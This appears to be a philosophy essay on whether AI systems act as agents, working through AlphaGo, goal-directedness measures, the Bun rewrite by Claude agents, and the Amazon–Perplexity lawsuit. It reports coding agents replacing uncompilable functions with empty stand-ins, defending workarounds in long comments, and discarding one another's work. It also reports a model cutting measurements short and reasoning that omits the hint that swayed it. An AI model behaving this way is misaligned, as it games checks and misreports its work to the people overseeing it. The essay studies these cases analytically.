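AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of the second game, when it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Strong players rarely pressed down on a stone from so high up, because it seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Some commentators first thought the move was a mistake. The policy network had given it a very low probability, but the search kept finding that it led to good positions, and AlphaGo won the game. AlphaGo had clearly done more than imitate the human games in its training, but that alone is not a reason to think it wanted anything.

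### Predicting a player by what it wants

In Dennett's *intentional stance*, we predict what a system will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly given them. We can also predict a system from its physics or its design, but during a game Lee could not calculate what the chips would do, and knowing that the program contained a value network would not have told him where the next stone would go. He had to predict AlphaGo's moves by assuming that it wanted to win.

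AlphaGo sometimes gave away points late in a game that it was winning, which puzzled people who expected it to win by as much as possible. Its value network estimated the chance of winning, not the margin, so it rated a safe win by half a point above a risky win by twenty. We can therefore predict these moves by assuming that AlphaGo wants to win, but not by assuming that it wants as many points as possible.

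Move 37 is harder to predict using the intentional stance. The experts watching knew that AlphaGo was supposed to be trying to win, but they did not expect the move. Predicting a sensible player's moves requires knowing which moves are sensible, and AlphaGo was better at judging that than the experts were. The stance was therefore more reliable for predicting the result of the game than for predicting the moves.

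On Dennett's instrumentalist view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict it in this way. A critic might reply that we can predict a system well without knowing whose goal we have found, since we would predict the same behavior from a thermostat whether we attributed the wish for a warm room to it or to the householder.

### Learning from the outcome

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin uses the way a system learned to judge whether it has goals. In supervised learning, developers give a system examples with the right answers, and it adjusts until its own answers match. Spam filters usually learn this way. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, its action affects what it faces next, and the reward may come much later. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough to meet the philosopher Fred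 Dretske's criteria for agency.

Butlin thinks Dretske's criteria miss the fact that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for. A Go program can learn to sacrifice a stone because games with that sacrifice tend to end well, whereas a spam filter does not learn to let one message through so that the next will be easier to sort. Butlin concludes that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals and supervised learning does not. He calls a system with goals of this kind a minimal agent, the most basic sort of agent.

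AlphaGo learned both from human moves and from the outcomes of games. In the design that DeepMind published in 2016, the policy network that guided the search had learned only to predict human moves. The researchers had also trained a version by reinforcement learning, which played better on its own, but the search worked better with the human-trained version. The value network learned to rate positions from the results of self-play games. AlphaGo's choices depended on those ratings, so it probably passes Butlin's test.

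How well a system performs doesn't affect whether it is a minimal agent. MENACE, a set of matchboxes, learned from games it had won and lost, so it can be a minimal agent even while it still plays badly. A translation program that learned only from examples is not a minimal agent, even if it translates better than most human translators.

One worry about Butlin's test is that it depends so much on a system's past. Suppose someone typed in an exact copy of AlphaGo's networks by pure chance. The copy would play just as AlphaGo does, even though it had never learned anything, and it would be odd to say that only the original was trying to win.

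### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not have adapted to a wider pipe.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability *p* = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left.

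If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It may keep its footing when the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its chance of cheese is therefore 0.70, against 0.30 if it chooses left. The better choice depends on both the ice and the cheese:

| *p*, chance of ending up on the chosen side | *q*, chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
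|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse counts as an agent if it switches sides to suit the second and third rows once it has had a chance to learn about the change, but not if it always turns right. In the first row, both kinds of mouse behave identically and get the same amount of cheese, so we can't tell them apart by their success in that row.

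The same method can show what the mouse is after. Suppose the experimenters change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues don't consider a thermostat an agent, because it would not adapt to a heater that cooled the room. They do consider the thermostat and the process that created it an agent when taken together, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about such a heater. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

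During the match, AlphaGo's networks were finished in this sense. If the organisers had announced that the player with less territory would win, the value network would have kept rating positions by the old rule. By this definition, the agent was AlphaGo plus its training, and the program that played Lee was closer to the thermostat.

The tree search complicates this a little. It explored future positions by simulating the rules, so if the programmers had changed the rules in the simulation, AlphaGo might have chosen different moves without retraining. That seems comparable to letting the mouse find out about the ice. The invoice-chasing agent adapts more easily still, since it can try another folder after an error message.

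### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, and built on Dennett's intentional stance. They take a possible goal and express it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. They then work out how systems with that goal would behave at every level of competence, assuming as little else about them as possible. Finally, they pick the level that best predicts the real system's choices and compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision, the measure is:

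MEG = max over β of E[ log P(*d* | *s*, β) − log(1/*n*) ]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". Here *s* is the situation, *d* is the action the system takes and *n* is the number of actions available. P(*d* | *s*, β) is the probability that a system with the goal in question and competence β takes that action. This probability is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of *d*), so at β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. E is the average over the system's actual behavior. When there are several decisions, their terms are summed.

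MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with another mouse, which can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts the 80% exactly. The average log probability is then −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing between two options, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. A Go program that reliably lost could therefore be as goal-directed as one that reliably won.

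In one of their experiments, set in a small grid world, they enlarged the area that counted as reaching the goal and measured the best policy each time. Its score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When many ways of behaving would achieve a goal, achieving it is weak evidence that a system was aiming at it. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol is strong evidence that it was aiming to win, because hardly any way of placing stones would have beaten him. This is probably the best argument for inferring goals from superior performance.

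However, nobody could calculate the score for AlphaGo, because that would require the expected utility of every move in every position, which means solving Go. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method may be intractable even in much smaller problems.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that the measure assumes a single agent whose surroundings do not react to it strategically. They imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one heads the wrong way, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just bad at following a scent. Each mouse's best choice depends on what the other is thinking, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Go is simpler in one respect, since the players take turns and see the whole board, but it is still a strategic contest.

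Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should describe a goal. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. AlphaGo's wasted points help to distinguish the goal of winning from that of winning by a large margin, but not from that of reaching a position the value network rates highly. Winning and reaching such a position differ only when the network is wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

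### The choice of frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether a system meets each of four conditions for agency depends on a choice that facts about the system do not determine. They call the full set of choices a reference frame. The conditions are that the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. We can, for example, describe a broken thermostat stuck at twenty degrees as having the goal of setting the room to twenty degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

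If they are right, every test so far depends on a frame:

| Test | What someone must choose first | What this does to the verdict on AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Which other predictions are available | For Lee, "it wants to win" was the best prediction he had. An engineer with the code could rerun the program. |
| Butlin's learning test | Whether the system includes its past training | Over months of self-play AlphaGo learned from outcomes. During the match it learned nothing. |
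| Kenton and colleagues' causal test | Which variables to include, and whether training counts as part of the system | The program together with its training adapts to new rules. The finished networks do not. |
| MacDermott and colleagues' measure | Which outcomes a goal may concern | Winning is a demanding goal. If making exactly these moves can also be a goal, any program that always makes the same moves gets the highest score. |

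The people who designed the tests already acknowledge some of these points. Kenton and colleagues note that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are in the model. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would be uninformative. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say a formal proof is still to come.

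Frame-dependence is less damaging than it sounds. Speed also depends on the frame, but traffic law can still enforce speed limits because it measures speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but their argument shows only that different frames can give different verdicts. Some frames may still be better than others for a given purpose, and they suggest predictive power as one way to choose. Treating AlphaGo as wanting to win helps someone preparing to play against it, but could mislead someone about to use it under new rules. As with Floridi's levels of abstraction, we should say which frame we are using before we argue about the verdict.

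### Performance and effort

Performance can also mislead us about how hard a system is trying. A player who cares a great deal but misreads the board may do no better than a strong player who can't be bothered. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved if it had used its abilities fully:

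goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The tests used simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of about 10%, so it needed several readings. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully in the tower task.

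With four blocks, for example, a random pair averages about 15 cm in height and the tallest pair is about 17 cm. If a model could find the tallest pair but built towers that averaged 16 cm, it would score 0.5.

In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs on each task, using three, four and five blocks. One main task was only to measure the blocks' heights. In the others, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers despite random disruptions, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Most models were not fully goal-directed. All of them took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, generated a remark that it should probably take more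 measurements, and went ahead without them, building towers that were not the best it could have built.

More able models did not always score higher on goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so its goal-directedness score was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on that larger task but still scored very high, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. In a test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, though not nearly enough to close the gap, and telling it that its answer did not matter made it do worse.

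Much newer models have replaced these, so the scores are now useful mainly for illustrating the method. A model that stops measuring early might also be pursuing a different goal, because developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its instructions.

Hidden goals are a larger problem in more capable systems, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. It points out that a system with the wrong goals may still be helpful, because being helpful serves those goals too. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that trains a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal states, but the training needs examples that somebody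 has already labelled as goal-directed.

None of these tests requires a system to be better than people. A beginner who loses every game of Go may be trying as hard as Lee was. Lee's strength matters only because it made an accidental win very unlikely. An impossibly large table that stored AlphaGo's reply to every possible position would also have beaten Lee, with the same moves, and would get the same score from MacDermott and colleagues. But it would keep giving the same replies even if the rules changed.

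AlphaGo's victory is good evidence that either the program playing the match or the training process that produced it was aiming at a win. The match could not show which, because its rules stayed the same throughout.

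## The Bun rewrite and whether an AI system acts on plans and reasons

Unlike AlphaGo, an AI agent on a long job usually writes down what it is going to do, and often why, before doing it. These notes look a lot like the intentions and reasons that the standard account of action requires. In May 2026, AI agents relied on such notes to translate all of Bun, a widely used piece of software, from one programming language into another in eleven days.

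In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) described how he and the agents rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner first wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers must decide when a program frees the memory it uses. If they forget to free memory, the program slowly fills the computer's memory, and if they free the same piece twice, the program may crash. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a form the computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought a small team would need a year to rewrite them. He decided to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 could do it.

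Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his own employer's product. An outside programmer, Simon Willison (2026), confirmed one part of the story. He searched the files of Anthropic's coding tool on his own computer and found an unreleased version of Bun, which fits Sumner's claim that the tool already runs on the rewrite.

### Who decided what

Sumner set the goal and made the two largest decisions. He chose to replace all the code at once and to keep the Rust close enough to the Zig that his team would still recognise it. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents worked out which part of the program should control each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a second file. Sumner read over both files.

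About 50 workflows did the rest. A workflow here is a script that hands out tasks to many copies of an agent, and Claude wrote and edited these scripts at Sumner's request. The work went roughly like this:

1. In a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files, one agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections.
2. The workflow repeated this for all the files. At their fastest the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at this stage none of the code worked.
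3. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which a workflow divided among 64 agents.
4. Agents then ran Bun's existing tests and fixed what failed. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner added the new code to the main version of Bun on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running. He estimated that the computing cost about $165,000.

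The reviewing agents caught many of the errors. They saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the translating agent wrote code that called another piece of software to close a connection, then let Rust free the connection's memory immediately, although the other software still needed it for a moment. The compiler accepted this, but a reviewer caught the error.

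Sumner spent most of the eleven days watching for problems in how the agents worked, and he preferred correcting the instructions that produced bad code to correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began to hide and discard one another's unfinished work, so he had Claude change the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for all the parts of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins and added long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within hours.

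The rewrite broke 19 things that had worked before, as far as Sumner knows, and the team has since repaired them. The rewrite also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

### How big a job it was

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. It would be easy to conclude that AI agents can now carry out a task three person-years long, but that would be a mistake. The usual yardstick is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR has human experts complete a set of mostly software tasks, notes how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve that predicts how likely a given model is to complete a task of a given length:

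P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts that chance at 80%. Both horizons measure how hard a task the model can manage, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

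The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's first results as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a shallow curve, with β about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete about 80% of the tasks that take a person half an hour and about 43% of those that take eight hours.

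In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so estimating it requires many tasks around that length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts only 31 tasks of eight hours or more among 228, so one faulty task can shift the result considerably.

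Another problem is that difficulty for AI may not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming this and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

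METR tried to extend the range of its tests in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they did worse than people.

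Bun was close to the opposite extreme. Its tests made over a million separate checks, and because they were written in another language, TypeScript, they worked on the Rust version without changes. Much of the rewrite could also be split into small pieces, like a thousand one-hour maths problems, which METR does not count as a thousand-hour task because they could be shared out. But the old code was full of circular dependencies, and untangling them required a view of the whole program.

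In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy writer and AI sceptic Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do. METR's chart shows Mythos Preview succeeding 80% of the time on four-hour tasks. On real work inside AI companies, Naam finds 80% success only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The Bun rewrite is compatible with figures that low, because if an agent fails a short task and a test catches the failure, another agent can try again and the job still gets done.

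### Whether a written plan is an intention

Bratman's theory of intention explains why having a plan differs from wanting something. A woman can want both to go to the sea on Saturday and to paint her kitchen that day. Once she decides to paint, the question is closed unless something important changes. She now has to work out the means, such as buying paint before the shop shuts, and she turns down an invitation that would take up the day. Her plan is partial, because she has not chosen the colour, but it settles enough for her to make further choices around it. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment that resists reconsideration, requires working out the means, and rules out conflicting options.

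Once the porting guide specified how to express a Zig pattern in Rust, an agent that met the pattern in a later file did not have to work it out again. The guide left details to be worked out in each file, and reviewers rejected code that departed from it.

A person's written plan usually reminds her of an intention that she already has. An agent that starts with an empty record has no earlier intention to be reminded of, so the text itself would have to serve as the intention. It might still be able to. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man with a failing memory who writes everything in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook was part of his mind. If they were right, an intention could also be in a file.

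But one of the 19 regressions came from a plan that nobody carried out. Bun keeps long filenames in blocks of memory. The translated code set the block size to 64, where the Zig code had 2,048. According to a comment in the code, 64 was a stand-in until "Phase B" supplied the proper value. The value stayed at 64, so Bun could hold only 270,272 long filenames, down from 8.4 million, and real projects exceeded that limit.

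The comment reads like an intention, but it didn't commit anyone to act. Human programmers often leave notes like this and forget them, but a forgetful programmer is still around and can remember later. The agent that wrote the comment finished its task, so the comment would have no effect unless a later agent had the job of looking for stand-ins. A written plan therefore functions as an intention only when something puts it in front of an agent at the right moment. The workflows did that for the porting guide, but evidently not for the comment.

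Following someone else's plan does not rule out having intentions of one's own. A bricklayer who works from an architect's drawing did not design the house, but she does intend to build this wall in this place. Bratman's theory gives the clearest results for agents who, like her, could have been doing something else. She has other plans that the wall might interfere with, and she sticks to building it anyway. The translating agents had no other plans, so it is hard to tell whether they were committed to the task or simply following the instructions in the record.

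### Whether the agents knew what they were doing

Anscombe was interested in how people know their own actions without observation. Someone pumping water doesn't have to watch his arm to know that he is pumping, and he can usually say why he is doing it. She called this practical knowledge, and illustrated it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what the man buys, the record is wrong, but if the man's own list doesn't match and he has not changed his mind, the mistake is in what he did.

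The porting guide worked like the shopper's list because when the code and the guide disagreed, the reviewers had the code changed. The translating agent was also like the shopper because it could generate "I'll translate this file next" before there was any translation to look at. The reviewers, like the detective, had to work out what it had done from the result.

Anscombe's "Why?" can be asked again of each answer, and the empty stand-ins show where the agents' answers would have run out. An agent could say that it replaced a function with an empty one to get the code to compile, and that the code had to compile so that Bun would run. But an empty function does nothing, so getting the code to compile this way doesn't help Bun run. A programmer who had the larger purpose in mind would have seen this, or would at least have known that she was cheating. The agents pursued the immediate goal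 but lost track of its purpose. However, Sumner had asked them to get the code to compile, and human contractors sometimes read badly drafted contracts just as literally.

It would be less fair to fault the agents for not knowing whether their code worked. Sumner had forbidden them to run the compiler while they translated, because it was slow. Davidson raised a similar case against Anscombe, in which a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies without knowing whether the tenth is legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally, although he didn't know he was doing so.

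### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The long comments are harder to interpret. An agent that describes a workaround as safe may have chosen it for that reason, or it may have chosen it because it was easy and then generated a defence because code with an explanation looks more acceptable. Larry's trip to the barber presented the same difficulty, since either the haircut or the soda would have explained it.

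Researchers can test a model for this by asking it the same question twice, the second time with a hint at the answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. Models have often left it out and given an argument about the subject of the question instead. People also sincerely give reasons other than the ones they acted on, so an inaccurate explanation does not show that a system has no reasons. But it does mean that we can't identify an agent's reasons from its notes alone.

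An AI agent allows a more direct check, which nobody could try on Larry. One can delete a sentence from the record, run the agent again from the same point, and see whether it still does the same thing. If it does, even over many runs, the sentence was probably not the reason. If the agent goes elsewhere when "the invoices are probably in this folder" is deleted, that sentence was at least part of what led it to the folder. This would satisfy Davidson's requirement that a reason cause the action, though a realist would still want to know whether the sentence expressed a belief.

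Sumner kept the translating agents' reasoning from the reviewers. He explained that an author, human or AI, wants its code accepted, and that this can bias its judgement.

### Which thing is the agent

In Sumner's account, one Claude wants the code accepted and another wants to find fault with it. Both ran on the same model, with the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. If the weights were the agent, a single agent would have wanted the same code accepted and rejected at the same moment. People can also have conflicting wants, but they don't normally need a written review to find out about them.

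The copy running on a particular machine is no better a candidate. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* cites an argument from Chalmers about the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world maintain the cart, but the shopper sees one cart with the same items in it. A conversation with a language model can likewise move between machines and remain the same conversation.

In the abstract that accompanies Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the thread of memory that a conversation builds up. He calls them quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, so that he can describe how they behave without first settling whether they have minds. One worry is that "quasi" seems to imply that all these beliefs fall short of ours to the same degree, when an agent may track thousands of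 files correctly and then lose sight of why it is compiling them.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these systems and neglects what it is like to deal with one. That experience may well matter more for someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year, but the mechanics matter more in the Bun case, where the question is what carried out the rewrite.

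Chalmers's idea of threads explains how the author and the reviewer could disagree, since each had its own record. It is less helpful for explaining the rewrite as a whole, which no single thread carried out. A great many threads each did a small part of the work, perhaps using tools to translate one file, and the files, the workflows and Sumner connected those parts.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, describes a chatbot as role-playing a whole range of possible characters at once, not a single fixed one. The reviewer fits this description well. It looked for faults because its instructions gave it the role of someone who assumes the code is wrong, and with different instructions the same model would have defended the code. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes a suggestion from the philosopher Jonathan Birch that makes the characters sound even less substantial.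 He suggests that ten underlying systems could be producing your chatbot "friend" along with millions of other characters for other people.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that we understand our dealings with chatbots as make-believe. If the characters chatbots play are fictional, perhaps nothing they do counts as action. But a reader of *The Lord of the Rings* is moved by Tolkien's story and never by Frodo himself, as *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* points out, whereas a language model responds to what its user has just written. This objection is stronger for agents with tools, because what they do has effects outside the fiction. An actor who competently removed someone's appendix while playing a surgeon would really have performed the operation.

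The role-play view may still be correct about desires. A model playing a fault-finder can find real faults without wanting to find any, and the standard account of agency requires the desire as well as the result.

Philosophers of the enactive school, who take living things as their model of an agent, would probably reject all these candidates. They expect an agent to be an individual that sustains itself through its own activity, to act by its own norms, and to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. Bun's agents did nothing to sustain themselves, and Bun's programmers had written the tests that distinguished good code from bad. The agents came somewhat closer to meeting the last condition, since they began work only when Sumner started a workflow but then chose their own next steps, often with nobody watching.

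An employee also works to someone else's standards on a job someone else began, and we don't deny that she acts. The enactivist can answer that she brought her own standards to work and would quit if the job violated them badly enough. Sumner's agents, by contrast, adopted each new rule as soon as he added it to their instructions.

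## Shopping agents and acting on a user's behalf

Sumner's agents worked on his own team's code, so nobody outside the company had to agree to what they did. A shopping agent spends its user's money in someone else's shop, and the owner may not want it there. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. The judges had to work out whether the shopper, Perplexity or the agent was visiting the site.

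### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, when a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. It can log in to the user's Amazon account and place an order.

Perplexity argued that the Assistant acts for the user, much like the browser feature that fills in her address. In its view, if she may shop on Amazon, she may do it with the software she prefers, so an agent with her permission has the same right to use the site as she does. Amazon argued that the agent is a separate visitor and needs Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Its spokesperson later compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying those apps should respect a restaurant's decision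 not to take part.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written as Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025) said that Perplexity had placed customers' orders in 2024 through a few Amazon accounts it managed, and stopped when Amazon objected. Perplexity's later service, Comet, used the customers' own accounts. Kaba complained that Comet passed itself off as Google's Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block within 24 hours. He demanded that Comet identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about AI agents in its store.

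Both companies also had money at stake. Amazon earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and an agent can skip the adverts. Amazon was developing its own shopping agents too.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally "accessed" its computers without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon could probably show this, and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued.

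The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures had used Facebook members' accounts with their permission and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the company broke the law by continuing. The court compared this to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can refuse to let him in even though he has the friend's permission to open the box.

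The Ninth Circuit suspended the order against Perplexity about a week later and heard arguments in June. Stockopedia reported that Judge Eric Tung suggested the case could be seen as the user giving Perplexity the key and Perplexity entering. He added that much depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August the court ruled for Perplexity without answering Hinderaker's question. The federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their view that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges therefore had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's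 Comet AI Agent* explains that the user's own browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did. The judges concluded that the access was the user's. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

The court decided who had entered Amazon's system, which is a different question from who had chosen what to do there. Similarly, if you tell a friend by phone which supermarket aisle to take and what to put in the basket, he enters the shop and you don't, even though you make most of the choices. The court limited its decision to computer access and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways.

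The ruling may also be less favorable to users than it looks. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman, whose blog carried it, asks where users stand legally if Perplexity isn't liable. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the court left its decision in place. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, and showed Muse users a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law, which fits the August ruling rather well, because if the shopper is the one visiting Amazon, she is also the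 one who agreed to its conditions.

At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Because employees are people, such a claim avoids the problem Amazon had in August. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead. The type of device could matter because the August ruling depended on the route the data took. If Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon directly for some devices, the court's reason for treating the user as the visitor would not apply to those devices.

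### What the law requires of an agent

Perplexity's claim that the agent stands in the user's place resembles an old idea in agency law. The American Law Institute set out the US version in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that courts often follow.

Say a collector sends an assistant to an auction to buy a clock for at most $500. They become principal and agent when she shows that she wants him to act for her and he agrees. She must also have control, meaning she can give him instructions and change them during the job. The assistant has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably believes she wants, based on what she has said and done. He may therefore bid $450 but not $700.

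But suppose the collector has told the auctioneer that the assistant buys for her, without mentioning the limit. If the assistant bids $700, the auctioneer can reasonably believe that he is allowed to. The assistant has *apparent authority*, and the collector must pay, though she can claim her loss from him. Apparent authority has to come from something the principal said or did, so the assistant could not create it just by telling the auctioneer he had permission. The assistant also owes the collector loyalty, so he must not take a secret payment from the seller or sell her a clock of his own without telling her.

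The Restatement concludes that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, the legal consequences for its user are the same as with any other tool.

Their definition requires two persons, and a program isn't a person in law. This also has a practical reason, since a duty of loyalty is worth little to the collector if she can't sue anyone for breaching it, and a program has no money of its own to repay her $200. The consent requirement is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Language models sometimes decline tasks, so an AI agent can at least produce something that looks like agreement, though it cannot take on a debt by agreeing.

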